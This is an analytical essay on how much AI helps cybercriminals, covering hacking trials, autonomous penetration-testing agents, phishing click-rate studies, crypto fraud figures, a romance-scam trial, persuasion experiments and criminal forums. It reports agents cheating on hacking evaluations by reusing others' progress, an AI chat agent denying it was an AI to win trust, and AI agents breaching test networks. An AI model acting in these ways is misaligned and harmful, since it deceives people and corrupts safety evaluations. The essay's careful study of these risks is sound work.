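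Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. With 39 people in each group, a trial like this has only about a 38 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which would take about 111 novices in each group. Detecting a true gain of 5 points, from 30 to 35 percent, would take nearly 1,400 in each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter test of significance for new causal claims, and by that standard detecting the 18-point gain would take about 190 novices in each group.

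An increase of 18 percentage points would matter a great deal outside the laboratory. If AI really raised the success rate from 30 to 48 percent, it would account for 38 percent of the successful attacks by people who used it.

RAND's trial was not unusually small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about their studies of what AI adds to human performance, and the median study had 110 participants (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a sensible provisional recommendation for such cases to state what a study does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show.

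If none of 78 people with AI had finished a harder chain, the true success rate would probably be below 4 percent, so the trial is decent evidence that these chatbots did not turn ordinary people into capable intruders in a day. It can't rule out a small but important change. If AI raised the success rate from 1 to 3 percent, we would expect about one success without AI and two with it in a trial of this size, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, the same change would mean 300 successes instead of 100.

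The speed-ups have a different problem, because they include only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers. If AI helps weaker people finish, their slower times can reduce the measured speed-up. Suppose 12 novices finish without AI in an average of four hours. With AI, 12 similar people finish in an average of two hours, and seven weaker ones also finish, in an average of five. The average with AI is then 3.1 hours, a speed-up of only 1.3 times, although the stronger novices worked twice as fast.

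### What the trial left out

RAND's participants attacked practice systems that nobody was defending. A real company might notice a clumsy intruder and lock them out, so a novice who needs a chatbot and several attempts could do much worse there. One researcher raised the same concern about a cybersecurity study with Paskov and colleagues: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Trials on practice systems are still useful for testing whether AI helps someone understand an exploit, but they can't measure how many more companies would be breached.

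The participants were also not criminals, who have money at stake and may spend months learning to get around a model's refusals. The trial may therefore understate what AI adds for a patient criminal without a good phishing kit. But criminals can also buy such a kit, or stolen passwords, and skip the stages where the chatbots helped most, so the trial may overstate what AI adds for those who do.

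Skilled attackers may benefit in ways that a trial of lower-skilled people can't detect. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest hacking models found that using them well might still take considerable expertise. If so, people who already know what to look for might gain the most. RAND's figures suggest larger gains for novices, but they come from weaker models and are too uncertain to settle the matter.

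Models can also change during a trial. A researcher on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A study lasting months can therefore measure a mix of model versions. Its results can also be out of date before publication, as more or less happened with RAND's.

### The same challenges, solved in under an hour

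Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

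This is a large change, since almost nobody in the trial had finished the harder chains in eight hours. But the models in the follow-up were newer, and they also ran commands themselves instead of advising a person. The follow-up can't separate these two effects, though the distinction may not matter much to someone worried about attacks.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. This is plausible, but researchers ran the agent, and a novice might misread its output or not notice that it was stuck. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) offers a little evidence that novices can use an agent successfully. A systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI agent on five contest challenges and solved four. Only a quarter of the human contestants in the comparison had solved the fifth. The study had one participant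 and no control group, so it doesn't show how often novices would succeed.

Agents may also take shortcuts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. Real attackers could benefit from this too, but a model that starts from a partly hacked system hasn't solved the same problem as a person who starts from scratch. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Anyone who compares an agent with a trial's control group should reset the systems each time and check how the agent got its answer.

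Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the overall trend. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network in early December 2026. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had extra protections and no planted route for an attacker to find. That makes it a better test than most, because a puzzle with a planted flaw is guaranteed to have a solution.

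Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organizations that the risk had changed for all of them. The RAND trial could still be right about the chatbots of 2025, but its "limited evidence of uplift" is not a finding about the AI that attackers can use now.

### Ten professionals against the agents

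The best comparison of agents with skilled people took place on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals were penetration testers or did similar work, breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Each had about ten hours.

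The researchers gave the same task to several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, which they had built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and sends copies to investigate different machines, and another component checks each finding before submitting it. Each finding's score combined its technical difficulty and seriousness, and exploiting a flaw earned more points than confirming it.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Score |
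|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That is impressive for models from 2025, but the exact rank doesn't mean much, because ARTEMIS led the next professional by 5.2 points and another serious finding by that professional could have reversed their order. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests.

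The study's best-known cost figure comes from its abstract, which compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and beat only half of the professionals, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

Cost per valid finding may be a fairer comparison. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the cheaper version and $66 with the better one. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or about $87 per finding at $60 an hour. So the agents were cheaper, but by much less than headlines about AI hacking suggest. These figures leave out the wages of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time, and they give easy and hard findings equal weight.

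The three GPT-5 entries in the table show how much a model's score depends on the software around it. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, but ARTEMIS used the same Claude model without refusals. A poor result from one agent is therefore weak evidence that a model can't help attackers.

Agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface and moved on to lesser flaws. The people gave up on an old server because modern browsers would not load its page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main weakness seems to have been not knowing where to look, and an experienced attacker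 could tell it.

The study is much better evidence about uplift than a comparison with people typing by hand would be, because the professionals used scanners and other automated tools, including one that tests websites for database flaws. They were much like the competent team with ordinary tools that the case studies needed for comparison. The university also checked its networks every month with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner, so the flaws that ARTEMIS found had survived a fairly good conventional defense, though Qualys may have reported some that nobody had fixed yet.

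However, Lin and colleagues did not include a scanner in the comparison, so nobody knows how it would have scored. Apart from ARTEMIS, the agents mostly submitted the kind of flaws that scanners find, so they may have added little to what a scanner could do. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. This probably helped both the people and the agents, but wouldn't happen in a real attack.

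### What should an agent working alone be compared with?

The natural baseline for a person with a chatbot is a similar person without one. This comparison doesn't work for an AI agent working alone, because without the agent there may be nobody to do the work. The attacker might instead have hired a professional, run a scanner or not attacked at all.

A trial like RAND's counts successes per person, which makes sense when each person can attack only one system at a time. But an attacker can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent, so successes per dollar is a more useful measure.

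Suppose a criminal has $600. That could hire a professional for ten hours to attack one company, with a 50 percent chance of getting in. It could instead buy 30 attempts by an AI agent, which would breach three companies, or a scanner that would try a known exploit on 10,000 companies and breach ten. The professional has the highest success rate, and the scanner breaches the most companies. But if only one of the agent's three victims had the flaw that the scanner looks for, the agent would add two victims for a criminal who already owns a scanner.

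The result also depends on whether the agent may use a scanner. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested AI systems for penetration testing and banned scanners such as Nessus and OpenVAS, which automate most of an assessment. The ban is useful for testing what the AI can do by itself, but a study of uplift would compare the scanner alone, the agent alone, and both together.

Tests also need to use the same computing budget to be comparable. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same budget. But a tenfold increase in the budget improved results by up to 59 percent, with no extra skill from the person running the test. Comparing an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget will therefore overstate how much of the improvement comes from the new model.

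Researchers can still use random assignment to test agents if they assign the targets instead of the people. They could build 300 copies of a defended network with varied flaws, then randomly assign 100 to an agent, 100 to a scanner and 100 to novices with a rented kit. Agents are easy to rerun, so statistical power would be much less of a problem in testing them than it was for RAND, but recruiting 100 novices would be as hard as ever.

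Measuring what people contribute once agents do most of the work requires a separate comparison. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave 41 contestants an AI assistant and compared them with autonomous agents on the same new challenges. This design can show whether human involvement improves or worsens the AI's results, but it can't show how much AI helps people, because all 41 contestants had it.

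## Does AI make phishing, fraud and propaganda work better?

Trials like RAND's test whether AI helps people break into computers, but phishing, fraud and propaganda depend on deceiving or persuading people. Reports on them often conflate the claims that AI now writes more of the messages, that those messages deceive more people, and that total losses are higher as a result. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

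If AI wrote half of all phishing emails but they worked no better than templates, half of the victims would have read an AI-written email, but there would be no more victims than before. Even if the AI's emails fooled more people, losses might not rise, because banks might stop more of the payments or the criminals might never use the extra passwords they stole.

### How much malicious email does AI write?

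The best estimate comes from *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which the email security company Barracuda produced with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. It reports that by April 2025 AI wrote 51 percent of spam but only 14 percent of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer.

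Spam doesn't come with its author's name, so the researchers needed a way to check their detectors. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. If a detector attributed one of those emails to AI, it was almost certainly wrong, which gave the researchers a false-positive rate. An analyst who also knows what share of AI-written emails the detector catches can estimate the true share:

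AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For example, suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human emails, catches 80 percent of AI emails and flags 41 percent of this month's spam. The estimated AI share is then (41 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 51 percent. The estimate will be too high if human writing has changed since 2022, perhaps because people have started to write like chatbots, and too low if criminals use models whose writing the detector often misses. It also doesn't measure how much AI contributed to each email, since a criminal may have written the whole email and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

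*SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites a much higher industry estimate, that 82.6 percent of phishing emails show signs of AI use. "Signs of AI use" could mean many things, so this estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Barracuda's figures.

Any estimate of AI's share of spam also needs a comparison with ordinary email. The security company Mimecast trained a model to estimate how much email of all kinds is written by AI, and found that the amount was rising. If office workers and spammers both use chatbots more each year, a growing AI share of spam mostly shows that spammers are adopting chatbots along with everyone else.

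The researchers found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but sounded about as urgent. Attackers also seemed to be using AI to word the same message in several ways, which spammers' template programs already did. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao, the lead author, as saying that better writing makes spam "potentially more convincing". The study counted emails but did not measure how many people they fooled.

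The AI-generated summary in *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, omits the original "potentially" and states that the shift to AI-generated email has made phishing and scam emails more convincing and has increased the risk of cybercrime. It also attributes over half of "all spam and malicious emails" to AI, although AI wrote only about one in seven of the business email compromise messages.

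That difference matters for losses because a single fraudulent wire transfer can cost a company more than thousands of spam emails earn. AI's share may therefore be highest among the least lucrative messages. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, was more worried about cheap voice cloning. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he predicted that impersonation would become much more effective once attackers widely adopt voice cloning.

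### Do AI-written emails get more clicks?

Researchers usually measure how well phishing emails work by sending harmless ones and counting who clicks the link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early experiment with 112 people, found click rates of up to 44 percent for emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and up to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using a method based on the psychology of persuasion.

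The most famous result is from the following year. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. The results were:

- An ordinary phishing email: 12 percent clicked.
- An email by human experts: 54 percent.
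- Emails by an AI tool working alone: 54 percent.
- Emails by the AI tool with a person checking them: 56 percent.

The AI's uplift is 42 percentage points and the attributable fraction is 78 percent compared with the ordinary email, but both are zero compared with the experts.

For the ordinary email baseline, the researchers started with spam from their own inboxes and made it less suspicious until email programs stopped blocking it. For the expert baseline, the experts wrote only one email, inviting people to join research projects, and sent it to everyone in their group. The AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote them a separate email about their own work.

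So one well-written email, with no AI and no research on individuals, did as well as about 25 personalized ones. A criminal could have written it once and sent it to the whole group. Heiding and colleagues point out that such an email would probably fail with a larger and more varied group, where AI could help. Researching and writing each personalized email by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the AI tool needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

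The groups were also very small. With about 25 people in each, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the AI and the experts runs from roughly −28 to +28 points, so the AI could have been much better or much worse.

These numbers have since been repeated without their context. *SoK* cites a click rate of up to 54 percent for "AI-enabled phishing operations", against roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. If these are Heiding's figures, as they appear to be, "traditional campaigns" means one toned-down spam email sent to about 25 people, and *SoK* leaves out the experts who also got 54 percent. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment, not a new result.

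Larger tests of generic emails have found little difference between human and AI writing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested both in a large organization, and the proportion of people who opened the emails, clicked the links and entered data was about the same for each kind.

### A trial with 7,700 people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) is a much better test. It sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. Software searched the web for each email address, had one AI model summarize the results, and had another write an email based on the summary. As a human baseline, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalized emails using the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each.

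The sign of the uplift depends on which emails are compared:

| AI emails | Human emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding: personalized, 54% | Ordinary spam, 12% | +42 points |
| Heiding: personalized, 54% | One email by experts, 54% | 0 |
| Czybik: personalized, 10.0% | Generic, 4.1% | +5.9 points |
| Czybik: generic, 3.7% | Generic, 4.1% | −0.4 points |
| Czybik: personalized, 10.0% | Personalized, 24.2% | −14.2 points |

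Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. But part of that difference comes from who received each kind of email. The AI could personalize emails only for employees with information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any, who seem to click less.

As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have information online. Averaging their results gives click rates of about 4.9 percent for the human-written email and 6.8 percent for the AI-written one. The rate for personalized emails was 10.4 percent of those delivered (the published 10.0 percent is a share of those sent). Among similar people, AI personalization roughly doubled the click rate of the human-written email and raised that of the generic AI email by about half, which is a substantial effect but less than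 a tripling.

The two generic emails also had different topics. The human-written one was a password reset that resembled the university's earlier training exercises, and the AI-written one was an invitation to a survey. The difference in their results may therefore have little to do with whether a human or an AI wrote them.

The human expert did far better than the AI, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, but at seven minutes each, writing all 3,310 emails would have taken about 390 hours. Suppose a criminal with the same targets can pay for one long day of an expert's time. Without AI, the expert would trick 24 people and a generic email to the rest would trick about 160, or about 180 in total. The AI tricked 330, so its uplift over this baseline is about 150 clicks and the attributable fraction is 45 percent, even though each of its emails was much less effective than the expert's.

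The AI's emails cost about three cents each, including the web searches. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on a single graphics card, and they reasonably call their click rate a lower bound. In a small side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets. People with the least information online clicked more often (12.7 percent) than those with the most (6.3 percent), partly because the models tended to stray from the facts when given a lot of them.

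The university in the trial had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this may not have made phishing much easier, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The trial counted clicks, but someone who clicks may not go on to enter a password.

Some studies don't involve potential victims. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to rate AI-written emails against 6,000 real phishing reports. The models rated 75 to 92 percent of the AI-written emails as personalized, but only 8.6 percent of the real ones. This is evidence that AI can personalize emails that criminals usually don't, but not that more people would fall for them.

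### When AI makes phishing worse

In November 2026 Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a conference that relying on AI had made many attacks weaker. Her example, reported in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), was TA4903, a criminal group that used to send convincing emails impersonating US government agencies. Since the group adopted AI, the text of its emails often hasn't matched the subject lines or attachments, and some emails have been blank. It also builds its fake websites with AI coding tools, and their similarity makes them easier for targets to spot.

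Larson thinks that even correct grammar can be a disadvantage, since real people make mistakes. She called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", even though her company sells protection against such attacks. TA4903 is one of the few cases in which someone has compared the same criminals' work before and after they adopted AI.

But Larson probably notices bad AI use more often than good. A blank email or broken malware is easy to identify as careless use of AI, while a well-written email looks like a competent person wrote it. The group may also have accepted worse emails to send more of them. If it sends five times as many and each is half as likely to work, it gets 2.5 times as many victims. Larson does say AI has let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

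None of this evidence connects clicks to losses, and Verizon's breach records don't settle whether phishing of organizations has become more successful.

### Do scammers who buy AI tools earn more?

The best-known figures on AI and fraud losses come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scams with links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 for scams without them. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis identified the AI-linked scams by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency.

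The group "without AI" therefore includes anyone who used a free chatbot or paid for AI tools by credit card. If AI helps scammers, counting them in this group makes its effect look smaller. But large operations buy more of everything, including AI tools, and would take in more money even without AI.

This alone could produce a gap as large as the one Chainalysis found. Suppose there are 1,000 small scams that take in $500,000 each and 100 large ones that take in $5 million each, and that AI makes no difference to any of them. Chainalysis sees AI purchases by 5 percent of the small scams and 60 percent of the large ones:

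| | Small scams | Large scams | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen buying AI tools | 50 | 60 | $2.95 million |
| Not seen buying them | 950 | 40 | $0.68 million |

The scams that bought AI tools take in 4.3 times as much, although the uplift is zero.

The company's other figures fit this explanation fairly well. Tom's Hardware gives daily revenue of $4,838 for scams linked to AI and $518 for the rest. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives 35.1 and 3.89 transfers a day. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for scams linked to AI and $133 for the rest. If the figures are comparable, nearly all of the revenue gap comes from the number of transfers, and there is no sign that AI persuaded people to send more money at a time.

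Chainalysis compared different operations, so its numbers don't show "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", as The Next Web interprets them. AI could well increase the number of transfers by letting each worker talk to more victims, but so could hiring more workers. Chainalysis might be able to tell these explanations apart by following scams from before their first AI purchase to after it. It could compare them with scams of the same size that bought something else that month, such as a phishing kit. If revenue rose only for the AI buyers, that would be decent evidence that AI caused the increase.

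Some coverage attributed all the losses to AI. TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) did so in its headline, which covers the entire estimate for cryptocurrency fraud. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) blamed AI-assisted impersonation for a 1,400 percent rise in cases and $14 billion in losses. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* described AI-enabled scams as 4.5 times more profitable, but the figure is for revenue, and nobody has published the scammers' costs.

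A leading example of impersonation in these stories is a wave of messages pretending to be from E-ZPass, the American road toll system. DIGIT reports that a Chinese-speaking group ran this scam with phishing-as-a-service tools. Criminals were already renting this kind of automation before ChatGPT, so some of the growth in impersonation may have needed little or no AI.

### An AI and a person try the same romance scam

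In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs in Southeast Asia had forced to work as scammers. In one division of a scam compound, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff found targets and built their trust, mostly by text message.

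The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two new people on WhatsApp for a week. One was a person, but the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent waited before replying, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

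This is one of the few direct comparisons of AI with people at a central task of a real scam. However, the percentages represent ten volunteers who installed the app the AI recommended and four who installed the one the person recommended. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time if all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the person recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other.

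The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular duties. Real scammers have months of practice, and their bosses may punish them for missing quotas. But they often handle dozens of conversations at once, so they may be less attentive than the staff. Attention seems to have been one of the AI's main strengths, since volunteers sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

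All 34 scam insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish messages, draft replies and write to victims in languages they didn't speak. So for these gangs, the relevant comparison is between an AI agent and a worker who already uses a chatbot.

Gressel and colleagues heard of no gang that had automated a whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than an AI model, though the researchers expected this to change as prices fell. Gangs also left the last stage, in which the victim hands over money, to their most skilled people. An AI that is better at winning trust could bring more victims to that stage. But installing a free app is a small favor, and the trial can't show how many of the ten would have sent their savings.

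### A propaganda site before and after AI

Propagandists usually want to change opinions, so there may be no theft or payment to count. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a site with ties to Russia that adopted generative AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. The site doubled its output, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before.

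The site published more articles after adopting AI, but they were no more effective. If AI caused the whole increase, it accounts for half of the later articles. But a bigger budget or new orders from the site's sponsors may also have contributed. A comparison with similar sites that didn't adopt AI at the time would help separate AI's effect from these other causes.

Publishing twice as many articles doesn't necessarily persuade twice as many people, because the extra articles may reach the same readers or nobody at all. Scripts could already copy articles from other sites in bulk, so AI's advantage is more likely to be that it can rewrite each story with a particular slant, which used to require a writer.

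Much political use of AI isn't meant to deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, a different study with the same main title, draws on interviews with people who make or counter propaganda in India and Taiwan. It found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect. Creators in India often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. A count of AI-generated political videos would therefore include many that fooled nobody. Fakes that do deceive people should often be compared with a simple fake made without AI, such as an old photograph with a false caption.

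### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI can outperform skilled people comes from experiments on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 people for text conversations with a human or an AI. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

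The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The AI still won:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
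| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

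In a further experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Professional fundraisers are an unusually strong baseline, since even an attacker who could hire anyone would struggle to find better persuaders. The usual objection that a skilled person could have done the same therefore doesn't apply to this task.

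The AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its replies, which matters for judging attacks. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

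The AI's speed helps little in phishing emails, because the target reads one short message and decides whether to click. It also doesn't explain the result of the romance trial, where the agent deliberately sent short messages after humanlike delays. The AI may have won there because it was always attentive and friendly, or because the university staff were weaker opponents than the debaters. A scammer posing as an investment adviser could plausibly send long, detailed messages and gain more from the AI's speed.

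An attacker would also have to get the target to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to have conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, while most people can ignore a message from a stranger. Any donations came out of a bonus the participants had just received and went to a well-known charity, so they weren't risking their own money on someone they had reason to distrust. The human persuaders were also limited to text, while professional fundraisers and many fraudsters presumably do much of their work by voice.

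The effects on opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is a serious limitation for a propagandist who wants to change votes months later, unless the AI can talk to the same people repeatedly. It matters much less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

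## Are criminals replacing their old tools with AI?

Experiments can show that AI does a task well, but not whether criminals use it. A fraudster whose phishing kit still earns money has little reason to learn a new tool. Many criminals discuss, buy and sell their tools on underground forums, and researchers can read a lot of these conversations.

The most thorough study of such forums so far is by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They found that by mid-2026 criminals had taken up AI for ordinary programming, spam and some kinds of fraud, but that it had rarely replaced the tools they use to break into computers or knock them offline.

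### The Cambridge forum study

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of over 100 million forum and chat posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Far fewer were about AI, since "model" and "prompt" have many other uses.

The researchers chose 3,203 of these threads to read and sort by theme. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from groups of threads on similar topics. The other 2,603 were threads that a language model classified as being about using AI to write code. One researcher read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team later extended the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575.

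They considered two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a science fiction series, one person with AI agents could do the work of a gang. In the other, "vibercrime", criminals use AI to write code but their businesses stay much the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code.

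### What were they using it for?

Beginners mostly still preferred ready-made scripts. This makes sense because somebody has usually tested a script circulating on a forum, while a beginner may not be able to tell what is wrong with faulty code from a chatbot. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using AI to build working attack tools. Beginners also seemed to want to learn from other people, and had little interest in joining a forum to talk to a chatbot.

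In the RAND trial, novices appeared to gain more from AI than technical participants did. The novices had to solve the challenge themselves, and AI can help a great deal with learning to write an exploit. It can still add little for novices on forums, who can often download somebody else's exploit instead of writing their own.

People who could already program found AI more useful. They said it saved them time on routine code, though often in their legitimate jobs or hobby projects. It mostly replaced searching the web for error messages and copying other people's code. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw or make malware harder to detect. They also warn that people are bad at estimating their own productivity, so even the time savings are uncertain.

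Researchers found almost no discussion of AI changing botnets, denial-of-service services or ransomware. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services for setting up servers, managing hijacked devices or cashing out. This is somewhat surprising, because one might have expected AI to help with these chores first.

Forum users had most clearly adopted AI for schemes that earn very little per attempt. They were using chatbots to fill spam websites with articles, write cheap e-books and make social media bots sound more human. They still did much of the work by hand, such as editing text and adding content slowly enough to avoid a ban.

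Many of the people running spam websites said their income had been falling since 2024, partly because the public was asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. They used AI to publish more pages and make up the loss. Suppose a spammer has 100 pages that each earn $10 a month. If earnings halve to $5 a page and AI lets the spammer run 200 pages, the monthly income stays at $1,000. The spammer may well say that AI hasn't helped, but without it the income would have fallen to $500.

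Some romance fraudsters used AI to talk to more victims at once. Others used generated images and cloned voices to put more effort into a few victims. But users also complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that potential victims had grown warier of automated messages. AI could therefore be reducing some romance fraud while making the rest more convincing, and a count of AI-enabled scams would miss the reduction.

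### What changed in 2026?

From January 2026, forum users used Claude for vibe coding on a large scale, as programmers at ordinary companies were doing. Most of them wanted general-purpose code for an illegal business, not code for an attack. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and there were more complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. People often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

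Users also discussed AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and running bots. Some now asked for or advertised AI skills, while others pretended to resell access to Claude and kept the buyers' money. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding had become the normal way to work but had not brought the extra profit many had hoped for.

Prices for software work were falling too. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that a separate analysis by the security company Sophos found a similar fear among hackers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may eventually be indirect, if programmers who lose legitimate jobs turn to fraud. If one of them used an old phishing kit, nobody would record the crime as AI-enabled, even though it might not have happened without AI.

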